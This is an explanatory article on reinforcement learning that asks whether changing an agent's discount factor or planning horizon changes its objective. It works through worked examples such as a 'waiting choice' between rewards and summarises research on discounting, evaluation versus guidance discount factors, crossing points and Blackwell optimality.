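# Changes in discount factor and planning horizon as changes of an agent's objective

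## Rewards, discount factors and horizons, and what it can mean for an objective to stay the same

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over many steps. Two quantities determine how much future rewards count towards that total. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. Changing either can change what the agent does even if every reward stays the same.

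Whether a change in discount factor or planning horizon gives an agent a new objective depends partly on the agent and partly on what "objective" means. The question arises when one of two agents, or of two versions of one agent, takes a small reward now while the other waits for a larger one. They may value different outcomes, or they may value the same outcomes but weigh delay differently. A different weighting of delay may itself count as a different objective.

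### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds it from five parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function gives a number for each step the agent takes. For a cleaning robot, it might give 1 on every step in which the robot picks up dirt and 0 on all others.

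A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a reward at every step, and the return is the weighted sum of those rewards. Because chance usually plays a part, the return can vary even when the policy and starting state are the same. The value of a policy at a state is therefore defined as its expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. When there are finitely many states and actions and γ is constant and below 1, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state.

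Reward and return are easy to confuse. A reward belongs to a single step, and the return is the discounted sum of these rewards. The discount factor γ is used only to compute the return and is not part of the reward function.

### The discount factor

If r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ = 1, all rewards count equally, however late they come.

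*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95. It also gives earlier rewards more weight, which generally leads an agent to reach its goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. A designer who picks γ for the mathematical convenience of a finite sum therefore also affects what the agent does.

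Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step. If it ends with probability 1−γ at each step, the chance that it is still going t steps later is γᵗ, which is the weight in the formula. An agent that values all rewards equally but faces this risk of ending therefore ranks its options the same way as an agent that faces no such risk but discounts the future by γ.

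As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, 20 for γ = 0.95 and a little over 3 for γ = 0.7. Chen and colleagues call this number the effective horizon and note that it is proportional to the number of steps in which a reward loses half its weight (between 13 and 14 steps for γ = 0.95, about two for γ = 0.7). The horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step. In Murphy's example, a system acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds.

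Rewards at and beyond the effective horizon still count towards the return. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away keeps 36 per cent of its full weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as a number of steps after which all remaining rewards can change the return by no more than a chosen tolerance. For rewards between 0 and 1, discount weights scaled to add up to 1, and a tolerance of 0.05, this gives 59 steps for γ = 0.95 and 9 steps for γ = 0.7, roughly three times the rule of thumb in both cases.

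### Planning horizons and other discount functions

A discount factor makes later rewards fade. A fixed planning horizon cuts them off: the agent counts rewards up to n steps away and ignores the rest. Both are instances of a discount function, which is any rule that gives a weight to a reward according to its delay. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, set out three of them:

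- exponential (also called geometric) discounting, with the weight γᵗ at delay t;
- hyperbolic discounting, with the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience;
- bounded planning, with the weight 1 for delays up to n and 0 after that.

Exponential discounting removes the same proportion of the weight with each further step of delay, whereas hyperbolic discounting removes a smaller proportion each time. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first step of delay halves the weight and the third removes only a quarter of what was left. Psychologists and economists have found that this curve fits the choices of people and other animals better than the exponential one. Its changing rate allows a preference between two future rewards to reverse as they come closer. Because hyperbolic weights add up to an infinite total, Skalse and Abate mostly restrict themselves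 to environments in which every run ends after a limited number of steps.

A planning horizon differs from the length of the task. If a task always ends after a known number of steps, the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting, so a designer can set γ to 1. An agent with a planning horizon of two steps may face a task that lasts for thousands, looking two steps ahead each time it acts. An agent can also discount rewards within its planning horizon and ignore everything beyond it. Reports on AI progress often use "time horizon" in another sense. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organisation METR, it means the length of task, measured in working time for a human expert, that a model can finish with a given reliability.

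### The waiting choice

Suppose an agent has one decision to make, which we will call the waiting choice. It can receive 1 unit of reward immediately or 2 units three steps later. Both outcomes are certain, and the agent receives no other reward.

Taking the reward of 1 immediately gives a return of 1 whatever the discount factor γ, because an immediate reward is not discounted. Waiting three steps for a reward of 2 gives a return of 2γ³. For an agent with γ = 0.95, that is 2 × 0.857 = 1.71, so the agent waits. For an agent with γ = 0.7, it is 2 × 0.343 = 0.69, so the agent takes the immediate reward. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.79. The two agents have identical reward functions and act in the same world. Neither has made a mistake, since each picks the option with the higher return at its own γ.

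The agent with γ = 0.7 shows that the rule of thumb is only approximate. Its effective horizon is 3.3 steps, so the 2 units lie just inside it, but the agent still rejects them.

Under other discount functions, the choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later also depends on the function's parameters. An agent that counts only the next three steps, all at full weight, waits for the larger reward. If it counts only the next two, the delayed reward is worth 0 to it and it takes the immediate one. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 gives the delayed reward a weight of 0.625, for a return of 1.25, so it waits. With k = 1, the weight is 0.25 and the return is 0.5, so the agent takes the immediate reward.

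How a discount factor affects behaviour depends on the rewards available and when they arrive, so γ = 0.7 does not make an agent impatient in general. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) describes a choice between 1 unit now with nothing afterwards, and nothing now with 1 unit at every later step. Waiting has a return of γ/(1−γ), which is 2.33 at γ = 0.7, so the agent that would not wait three steps for 2 units waits here. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the options are 100 units at step three and 110 units at step four. An agent with γ = 0.95 prefers the 110 (89.6 against 85.7 after discounting), and an agent with γ = 0.75 prefers the 100 (42.2 against 34.8).

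### Three standards for "the same objective"

Whether the agent that waits and the agent that does not have the same objective depends on the definition used. If only the reward function matters, two agents share an objective when they get the same reward for the same step. Under a second definition, they share an objective when the same policies are optimal for both. A more demanding definition requires the ranking of all policies by expected return to be the same for both.

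An example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows why the ranking of bad policies matters. A robot moves on a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is just "reach the goal as quickly as possible", walking straight into the fire and standing still forever are both failures, and the description doesn't rank one below the other. Most people who set the task would want that ranking. Abel and colleagues conclude that a good account of a task must leave room for preferences among behaviours that are not optimal. Similarly, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a "task" primarily as an ordering of policies, with a set of optimal policies as the alternative.

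Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that reward functions with the same policy ordering always have the same optimal policies, but reward functions with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently. Both comparisons hold for a particular discount factor and transition rule, so two reward functions can match in one environment but not in another.

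The waiting choice barely shows the difference between the last two standards, because with only two options the best one fixes the ranking. A third option, 1.5 units of reward six steps later, makes the difference clearer. At γ = 0.95 its return is 1.10, so the ranking is 2 units later, then 1.5 units later, then 1 unit now. At γ = 0.9 the returns, in the same order, are 1.46, 0.80 and 1. The agent still waits for the 2 units, but the other two options have changed places.

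| What changes | Same reward at each step? | Same optimal policy? | Same policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ falls from 0.95 to 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| γ falls from 0.95 to 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| γ falls from 0.95 to 0.9, with the third option on offer | yes | yes | no |
| Both rewards double, γ stays at 0.95 | no | yes | yes |

The rewards column has "yes" wherever only γ changes, because comparing rewards ignores the discount factor. Anyone who adopts this standard has therefore decided in advance that changing the discount factor or horizon never changes the objective. Comparing policy orderings takes the discount factor into account, because γ is part of every return used to rank the policies. Comparing optimal policies does too, but it detects a change only when it alters the top of the ranking.

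The row with doubled rewards shows that "same reward at each step" is not simply the laxest of the three. Doubling the rewards, to 2 units now or 4 units later, changes every non-zero number in the reward function but does not change any decision. Someone who wants the reward function to represent what the agent is after will normally want to ignore such a rescaling, and by doing so has already begun to judge objectives by how they rank behaviour.

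A change in discount factor can affect an agent's behaviour even when it leaves the policy ordering unchanged. When γ falls from 0.95 to 0.9 in the original waiting choice, the objective stays the same by all three standards, yet the advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.71 to 0.46. This makes no difference to an agent that always picks the better option. Many models of human choice, however, assume a noisier agent, which picks better options more often but not always. In the common "Boltzmann-rational" model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. With the model's noise setting at 1, the agent would wait 67 per cent of the time at γ = 0.95 and 61 per cent at γ = 0.9, so an observer who counted its choices could notice the change.

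Researchers' usage does not settle which standard is right. Gan and colleagues write that an agent whose discount factor varies over time pursues a different objective at each step. By "objective" they mean the discounted sum itself, so changing the discount factor changes the objective by definition. Abel and colleagues list several things people call a task, including the reward function alone and the reward function paired with the discount factor. In their own proofs, they mostly treat the discount factor as part of the environment, like the transition rule, rather than as part of what the agent is asked to do.

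## Deciding whether a discount factor is part of the goal or part of the method

Suppose an agent's discount factor γ falls from 0.95 to 0.7, so in the waiting choice the agent now takes 1 unit immediately instead of waiting for 2. Whether its goal has changed depends first on what γ stands for. Researchers interpret γ in four ways, and a fall in γ means something different under each.

### Four readings of γ

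γ may express a preference about when rewards arrive. To the agent with γ = 0.7, 2 units three steps from now are worth 0.69 units today, and no further information about the world would change that. If γ falls, the agent wants something different. Designers sometimes build in such a preference on purpose: *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts a language model's reward for a correct answer by the length of its reasoning, to make the reasoning shorter.

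γ may also stand for the risk of being stopped at each step, as in Murphy's interpretation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, spell out a further condition: the agent does not care what happens after its death. On this reading, the fall from 0.95 to 0.7 means that the risk per step has risen from 5 to 30 per cent, and the chance of surviving to collect the 2 units has dropped from 86 to 34 per cent. The world has changed, or the agent's beliefs about it have, but its goal has not. The supposition that the agent does not care about the time after its death is itself a claim about its goal, though. An agent that wanted the 2 units to arrive whether or not it was still running would have no reason to discount them for this risk.

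A third, purely mathematical use of γ is to keep the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends. Both 0.7 and 0.95 do this, so a designer who wants only a finite sum will regard the agent's new impatience as a side effect. The waiting choice has a finite sum even without discounting, so the designer could set γ to 1, and the agent would wait.

Finally, a low γ can protect an agent with a poor model of the world from its own bad predictions. The 2 units it expects three steps from now may not exist, and such errors tend to grow with distance. Lowering γ reduces the agent's reliance on distant predictions. This is a change of method, and a better model would be a reason to raise γ again.

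A discount factor can serve several of these purposes at once, and the agent's behaviour in the waiting choice does not show which ones. At γ = 0.7, the agent takes the 1 unit under all four readings.

### Arguments for counting γ as part of the goal

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a constant γ from the start. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, instead asks what a rational agent's preferences must be like and what kind of discounting follows. The preferences are over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and over lotteries between such pairs. Pitis imposes seven axioms. The first four are the standard ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which guarantee that an agent's preferences can be written as a numerical utility whose expected value it maximises. The other three concern time:

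- If two policies produce exactly the same course of events from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- The agent ranks plans for the steps after its current action in the same way before and after taking that action.
- Following one policy for n steps and then switching to another comes as close as one likes, in utility, to following the first for ever, if n is large enough.

From these axioms Pitis derives a formula for the utility of taking action a in state s and following policy Π afterwards:

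U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

Here R is a reward, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. Γ serves as the discount factor, but it may vary with the state and action.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no constant γ can represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down one level at a time but never climb. Staying on the high path forever has utility 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Starting on the middle path and jumping down immediately has utility 80, and jumping one step later has utility 70. Starting on the high path and jumping down twice in a row has utility 70, or 60 if the agent first spends one extra step on the high path.

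With γ = 0.9, an extra step on the middle path lowers the utility from 80 to 70, so its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An extra step on the high path lowers the utility from 70 to 60, so its reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path forever then has a value of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path forever has a value of −30. This reverses the intended preference, which gave the high path a utility of 50 and the middle path 0. The same reversal happens for every constant γ below 1. If Γ can vary, all the utilities can be reproduced with a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5 for each step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875 for each step on the middle path.

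Γ can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In a variant of the example, the agent slips off the high path half the time. Pitis sets Γ to 1.2 for trying to stay there, and the attempt still has a finite utility (182.5) because the agent is practically certain to slip eventually.

A constant γ is always enough if having the same objective means having the same optimal policies. Pitis proves that, for any constant γ below 1, some reward function gives the same optimal policy and optimal values as the agent's true utilities. But a constant γ is not always enough if having the same objective means ordering all policies the same way, because it reverses the order of the two inferior paths in the cliff example. This ordering matters because most agents never find the best policy and have to choose among inferior ones.

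White (2016) makes a more practical argument in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, separating the environment from the task. The environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. The task consists of a set of policies, a reward function, a discount for each transition, and a measure of how much each state matters. The same office building can then be used for two tasks, such as reaching the kitchen and reaching the conference room. A discount of 0 on a single transition ends an episode, so a designer can switch between episodic and continuing tasks without changing the environment.

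In White's demonstration, a simulated taxi collects a passenger and receives a small penalty for every turn, doubled when the passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at pick-up, the taxi minimises turns on the way to the passenger, ignores which way it will be facing afterwards, and ends with a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at pick-up and 0.99 elsewhere, it takes a different route and ends with −7.7. The rewards for each step are the same in both runs. But White calls the second route optimal because its total reward is higher, so even in this example the discount at pick-up is partly a means of increasing total reward.

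Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, tie γ to the goal most directly. They define a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. The definition does not refer to the environment. They add one axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers history A to history B, putting the same step in front of both must shrink the strength of that preference by a factor γ that depends only on the step. They prove that a reward function and a discount between 0 and 1 for each transition can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

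Lotteries can measure exactly how strongly an agent prefers reward now to reward later. An agent with γ = 0.7 is indifferent between a 59 per cent chance of 2 units of reward one step later and a 41 per cent chance of 2 units now, with nothing otherwise in either case. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the chances are 51 and 49 per cent. An observer could therefore work out γ from the agent's preferences alone. When the discount factor describes preferences in this way, two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors have different preferences and so, by Bowling and colleagues' definition, different goals.

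Their theorem does not establish whether the γ in a particular program represents a preference. It also excludes some goals, such as maximising one reward while keeping the expected value of another at or above zero. An option that breaks this constraint is worse than one that satisfies it, but it can become acceptable, and even the better choice, once both are mixed with a safe third option. This violates one of the standard axioms, so no reward function and discount can represent such a goal.

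### Arguments for keeping γ out of the goal

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting does not give a usable objective in tasks that never end. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal for a given γ if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy exists when the agent can represent every possible policy. But agents in large environments rely on function approximation, a compact formula such as a neural network that can represent only some of the possible policies. Among those, one policy will usually be better from some states and another from others, and the definition does not rank them.

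Scoring each policy with a single number requires deciding how much each state counts. One option is to count only the states where the agent starts, but Naik and colleagues object that an agent with an endless life may never return to them. Another is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The expected reward is then the same at every step, r̄, and the discounted return is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, or r̄/(1−γ). The policy with the highest r̄ therefore has the highest return whatever γ is, so the objective has become the average reward per step and γ is only a setting of the algorithm.

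Common algorithms do not behave that way, as a repeated version of the waiting choice shows. If every round lasts four steps whichever option the agent picks, taking the 1 unit averages 0.25 per step and waiting averages 0.5, so waiting is better by the average-reward standard. An agent that compares discounted returns each time it chooses, with γ = 0.7, still takes the 1 unit in every round. Naik and colleagues use a similar example, with 1 unit now or 2 units after five steps, and conclude that for such algorithms γ changes the problem being solved. They recommend maximising average reward directly. In theory, raising γ close enough to 1 would also lead to the right policy (a "Blackwell-optimal" one), but nobody knows in advance how close it must be, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

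The objection is weaker when there is a natural starting point. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) takes the discounted return from a fixed distribution of starting states as its objective, and defends this as the more natural choice when the aim is to produce one good policy at the end of training. Each policy then gets a single score that depends on γ. Naik and colleagues are right that γ alone does not define an objective in an endless task, but it can be part of one once somebody has decided how to weight the states.

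Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, remove γ for a different reason. They want one measure of intelligence for all agents across all computable environments, and any constant γ would build in a horizon. A horizon of 5 steps is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They point out that if the total reward from an environment can never exceed 1, discounting is unnecessary, because the sum is already finite and the rewards already include any time preference.

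The waiting choice can be rewritten in this form. If all rewards are halved to respect the limit, the environment for γ = 0.95 offers 0.5 now or 0.86 three steps later, and the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. For γ = 0.7, it offers 0.5 now or 0.34 three steps later. The agent behaves as before, but the change of discount factor has become a change in the reward function. Anyone who judges objectives by the reward function alone would say that the agent keeps its old objective in the original form and gets a new one in the rewritten form, although the two forms differ only in where the discounting is applied.

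Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant and note that it allows more complex time preferences than a list of discount weights does. They reply that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a 2011 follow-up, raises the practical problem that nobody can tell whether an arbitrary program will respect the limit on total reward. It uses undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length instead, partly because a constant γ gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has learned most. The original idea is still used, for example in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023).

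### Evaluation and guidance discount factors

Using separate discount factors for the goal and the method resolves much of the dispute. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which people use to judge the results, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to compute its policy. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and stays fixed, while the designer can choose the guidance discount factor freely.

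Jiang and colleagues show that using a guidance factor below the evaluation factor can help when the agent has estimated its model from limited data. With a perfect model and unlimited computation, it can only do harm. With γ = 0 and no ties, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition rule. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, their result implies that at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. Having more candidates increases the risk of overfitting, which here means picking a policy that only looks good because of accidents in the data.

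They also prove an upper limit on the loss from planning with an estimated model. It has two parts. If the largest possible reward is 1, the first part is

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)),

which is the cost of looking less far ahead than the evaluation demands, and it falls to 0 as γ approaches γ_eval. The second part comes from errors in the model. It shrinks as data accumulate but contains the multiplier 2/(1−γ)², which is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The best compromise therefore tends to lie somewhere in between, and to move up with more data. As a numerical guarantee the limit is weak: for γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 the first part alone is 90, when no policy can earn more than 100.

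Jiang and colleagues found support for the general pattern in experiments on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, with the evaluation factor set to 0.99. For each environment they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps, and computed policies with guidance factors between 0 and 0.99. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs it was still well below 0.99 on average. Planning with a lower factor therefore tended to produce policies that scored better when evaluated at 0.99.

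*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) explains part of this effect for temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each state towards the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The paper proves that lowering γ produces exactly the same learning steps as keeping the evaluation factor, γ_eval, and adding a penalty on large value estimates, provided the designer also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty's strength is (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ), or 0.05 for a reduction from 0.99 to 0.9. Such penalties are a standard remedy for overfitting and are not usually considered part of an agent's goal.

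The tests included simulated robots trained on at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged by total undiscounted reward. A discount factor γ of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data. The benefit of a lower γ varied considerably between tasks. In smaller grid environments, it was weaker when the data covered the states unevenly.

Later work gives reasons both to lower and to raise the guidance factor. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find support for shorter horizons, especially when the agent can't observe the full state. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), all the agents did poorly on a set of long tasks with rare rewards, and all improved when γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999.

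*SGR-OPSD* (2026) does the reverse and changes only the evaluation factor. It takes a fixed set of predictions about which of two actions is better in simulated household tasks and checks them against actual returns. With evaluation factors from 0.1 to 0.7, one method's predictions were right for 49 of 60 pairs, and at 0.9 for 46. At 1, a success counts the same however long it takes, so 29 of the 60 pairs were tied, and the method was right on 22 of the other 31. Only the standard for judging the predictions changed, so the paper refers to different return objectives.

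### Shorter lookahead as a limit on ability

A planning horizon can also be part of the goal or part of the method. The agent that looks only two steps ahead, and so takes the 1 unit in the waiting choice, may not be impatient. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, describe short horizons as a common way to save computation that risks worse plans even when the agent's model is accurate.

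Looking further ahead does not always help, though. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on the RockSample benchmark. With a fixed number of simulations, a medium search depth earned the most reward, because deeper searches spread the same effort over too many possibilities. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, based on how large the model's errors are around it, which made learning more efficient. In these cases the horizon changes with the agent's abilities, while the standard for judging its results stays the same.

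### A test for a changed discount factor or horizon

A discount factor or horizon is part of the goal if people use it to judge the results. It may appear in the definition of a benchmark score or in the designer's description of the task. Changing it changes the objective, even if the agent's program stays the same. If only the number used in planning or learning changes, the method has changed but the designer's objective has not. In the robot experiments of Amit and colleagues, for instance, every γ was a method setting because the score was always the undiscounted total.

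The next question is whether more computation or a better model would restore the old behaviour. If the agent that now takes the 1 unit goes back to waiting when given a deeper search, more data and correct information about its risk of being stopped, the cause was a limit on its ability or a belief about the world. If it correctly predicts that the 2 units will arrive, expects to be there to collect them and still takes the 1 unit, the cause is the weight it gives to later rewards.

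This second question needs care when γ is fixed in the program, because the agent will take the 1 unit at γ = 0.7 however good its model becomes, even if its designers chose 0.7 only as a precaution against a bad model. The question should then be whether the people or procedure that set γ would raise it again if the model improved. Jiang and colleagues, for example, also tested a procedure that picks the guidance factor by checking policies against held-out data, and it chose different values as the amount of data changed.

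The two questions can also have different answers. Suppose the designers judge results with a discount factor of 0.99, but the finished agent uses 0.7 and nobody can change it. The designers' objective is unchanged, and by their standard the agent makes poor choices. But anyone predicting what the agent will do should treat 0.7 as part of its objective, because the agent will keep using it to choose.

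## Working out whether a new discount factor or horizon changes what the agent should do

In a known environment, one can calculate whether a new discount factor γ or planning horizon changes which policy is optimal, whatever purpose γ serves. The reward function is held fixed, because a suitable new one could cancel the effect of a new γ. To test a new γ, one writes each policy's return as a function of γ, finds the values of γ at which two of these functions are equal, and checks whether any of those values lies between the old and new γ.

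### Crossing points

In the waiting choice, taking the 1 unit gives a return of 1 and waiting gives 2γ³, and these are equal at γ ≈ 0.794. The agent should wait if γ is above this value and take the 1 unit if γ is below it. Both choices are optimal if γ is exactly at it. The size of a change in γ is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A fall from 0.95 to 0.8 doesn't change what the agent should do, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.79 means it should take the 1 unit instead of waiting.

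The discount factor γ above which an agent waits for a larger reward depends on the delay. For a choice between 1 unit now and 2 units d steps later, it is 2^(−1/d), which is 0.5 for one step, 0.933 for ten steps and 0.993 for a hundred. When γ falls from 0.95 to 0.7, the agent switches from waiting to taking the 1 unit for every delay from 2 to 13 steps. With a delay of one step it waits at both values of γ, and with 14 steps or more it takes the 1 unit at both. Testing the agent only on delays of one step and twenty steps would therefore show no difference.

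The same method works for rewards that never end. If the agent must choose between 1 unit now and 1 unit at every later step, the two returns are equal at γ = 0.5, and the agent should choose the later rewards when γ is higher than that.

It also works when chance plays a part. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the reason. Under a fixed policy, the values of all the states satisfy

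v = r + γPv,

where v is the list of values, r the list of expected immediate rewards, and P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. This is a system of linear equations, and its solution for each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also such a ratio, and it equals zero only where its numerator does. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Two policies therefore either have the same return from a given state at every γ, or their returns cross a finite number of times.

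Comparing every pair of policies soon becomes impractical, since an environment with 10 states and 2 actions already has 1,024 policies. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use a theorem of Smallwood's to shorten the search. As γ passes a crossing point, the optimal policy needs to change in only one state at a time. To find how far γ can move before the current policy stops being optimal, they therefore need to compare it only with the policies that differ from it in a single state, and there are 10 of these in the example above.

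If the old and new γ are both known exactly, it is simpler to solve the problem at each value and compare the optimal policies. Finding the crossing points is worth the extra work when someone is unsure of an agent's γ, or wants to know how far γ can move without changing the optimal policy.

### Fixed horizons

For an agent with a fixed planning horizon, each option's return is the sum of its rewards up to the horizon. In the waiting choice, the agent waits only if it looks at least three steps ahead, so cutting its horizon from 100 steps to 3 doesn't change its choice, but cutting it from 3 to 2 does. An agent that also discounts waits only if it looks at least three steps ahead and its γ is above 0.794.

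The running totals of reward for two options can cross more than once as the horizon lengthens. Suppose an agent can either take 1 unit or wait for 2 units that arrive at step three, and waiting also brings a loss of 1.5 units at step five. The total for waiting is 0 through step two, 2 at steps three and four, and 0.5 from step five on. An agent that looks three or four steps ahead therefore waits, while agents with shorter or longer horizons take the 1 unit. Comparing the totals at the old and new horizons is enough to determine what the agent should choose now, but a horizon that moves forward with the agent can also make it depart from its plan later.

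### Intervals of γ with the same optimal policies

The calculation for γ has a finite answer in any environment with finitely many states and actions. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) states a general theorem that, in these environments, the range of γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each interval. The paper calls the values at which the set changes "irregular points". The waiting choice has one irregular point, at 0.794, and therefore two intervals.

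At an irregular point, every policy that is optimal just below or just above it is also optimal. The optimal policies on the two sides can be the same, however. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one route is optimal at every γ and a second route ties with it only at γ = 0.5. The set of optimal policies changes at 0.5, but an agent on the first route never has a reason to leave it.

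Feinberg and He describe the theorem as well known. Their own results limit how fast the best achievable return can change as γ changes, so someone who has solved a problem at one γ can estimate the best return at another without solving it again. The best return is also a continuous function of γ, so it does not jump at an irregular point. A new optimal policy is therefore only slightly better than the old one when γ has just passed the crossing. Taking the immediate reward, for a return of 1, is optimal at both γ = 0.79 and γ = 0.7. An agent that kept waiting would get 0.986 at γ = 0.79 and 0.69 at γ = 0.7.

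Returns cross at most once when the agent gives something up early for later gains, as in the waiting choice. They can cross repeatedly when gains and losses alternate. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options. Option A gives a reward of 1 now. Option B gives 6 one step later and −8 a step after that, for a return of 6γ − 8γ². Option C gives 8/3 one step later and −16/9 a step after that.

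| Option | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0 | −1.08 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |

A is the best option when γ is below 0.25, and B is best between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, A is best again, with a tie between A and C at 0.75. If γ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent should choose A both before and after the change, although the best option changes twice between those values. If γ rises gradually, the agent should choose B while γ is between 0.25 and 0.5.

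Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no general limit on how many times two policies can swap rank as the discount factor changes. For any even number of chosen discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which two policies swap rank at exactly those values. More swaps require more states. Turner and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment with n states, two trajectories can swap rank at most 2n − 2 times, which is 18 times for 10 states.

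### Blackwell optimality

There are finitely many irregular points, so the optimal policies stop changing once γ passes the highest one. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has at least one such policy. One way to prove this is to find, for every pair of policies and every starting state, the largest γ below 1 at which the two returns cross. There are finitely many of these values, so the largest is still below 1. Above it no two policies change order, so a policy that is optimal at one γ in that range remains optimal for every larger γ below 1.

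Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. If the old and new γ are both above it, the same policies are optimal under both. In the waiting choice the Blackwell discount factor is 0.794, so changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 does not change which policies are optimal.

The Blackwell discount factor can be higher than the γ from which a Blackwell-optimal policy is always optimal. In the example with three options, A is Blackwell optimal and is a best choice at every γ from 0.5 up. But the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75, because C is also a best choice at exactly that γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier papers often overlooked this difference and assumed that any optimal policy would be Blackwell optimal once γ had passed the lower value.

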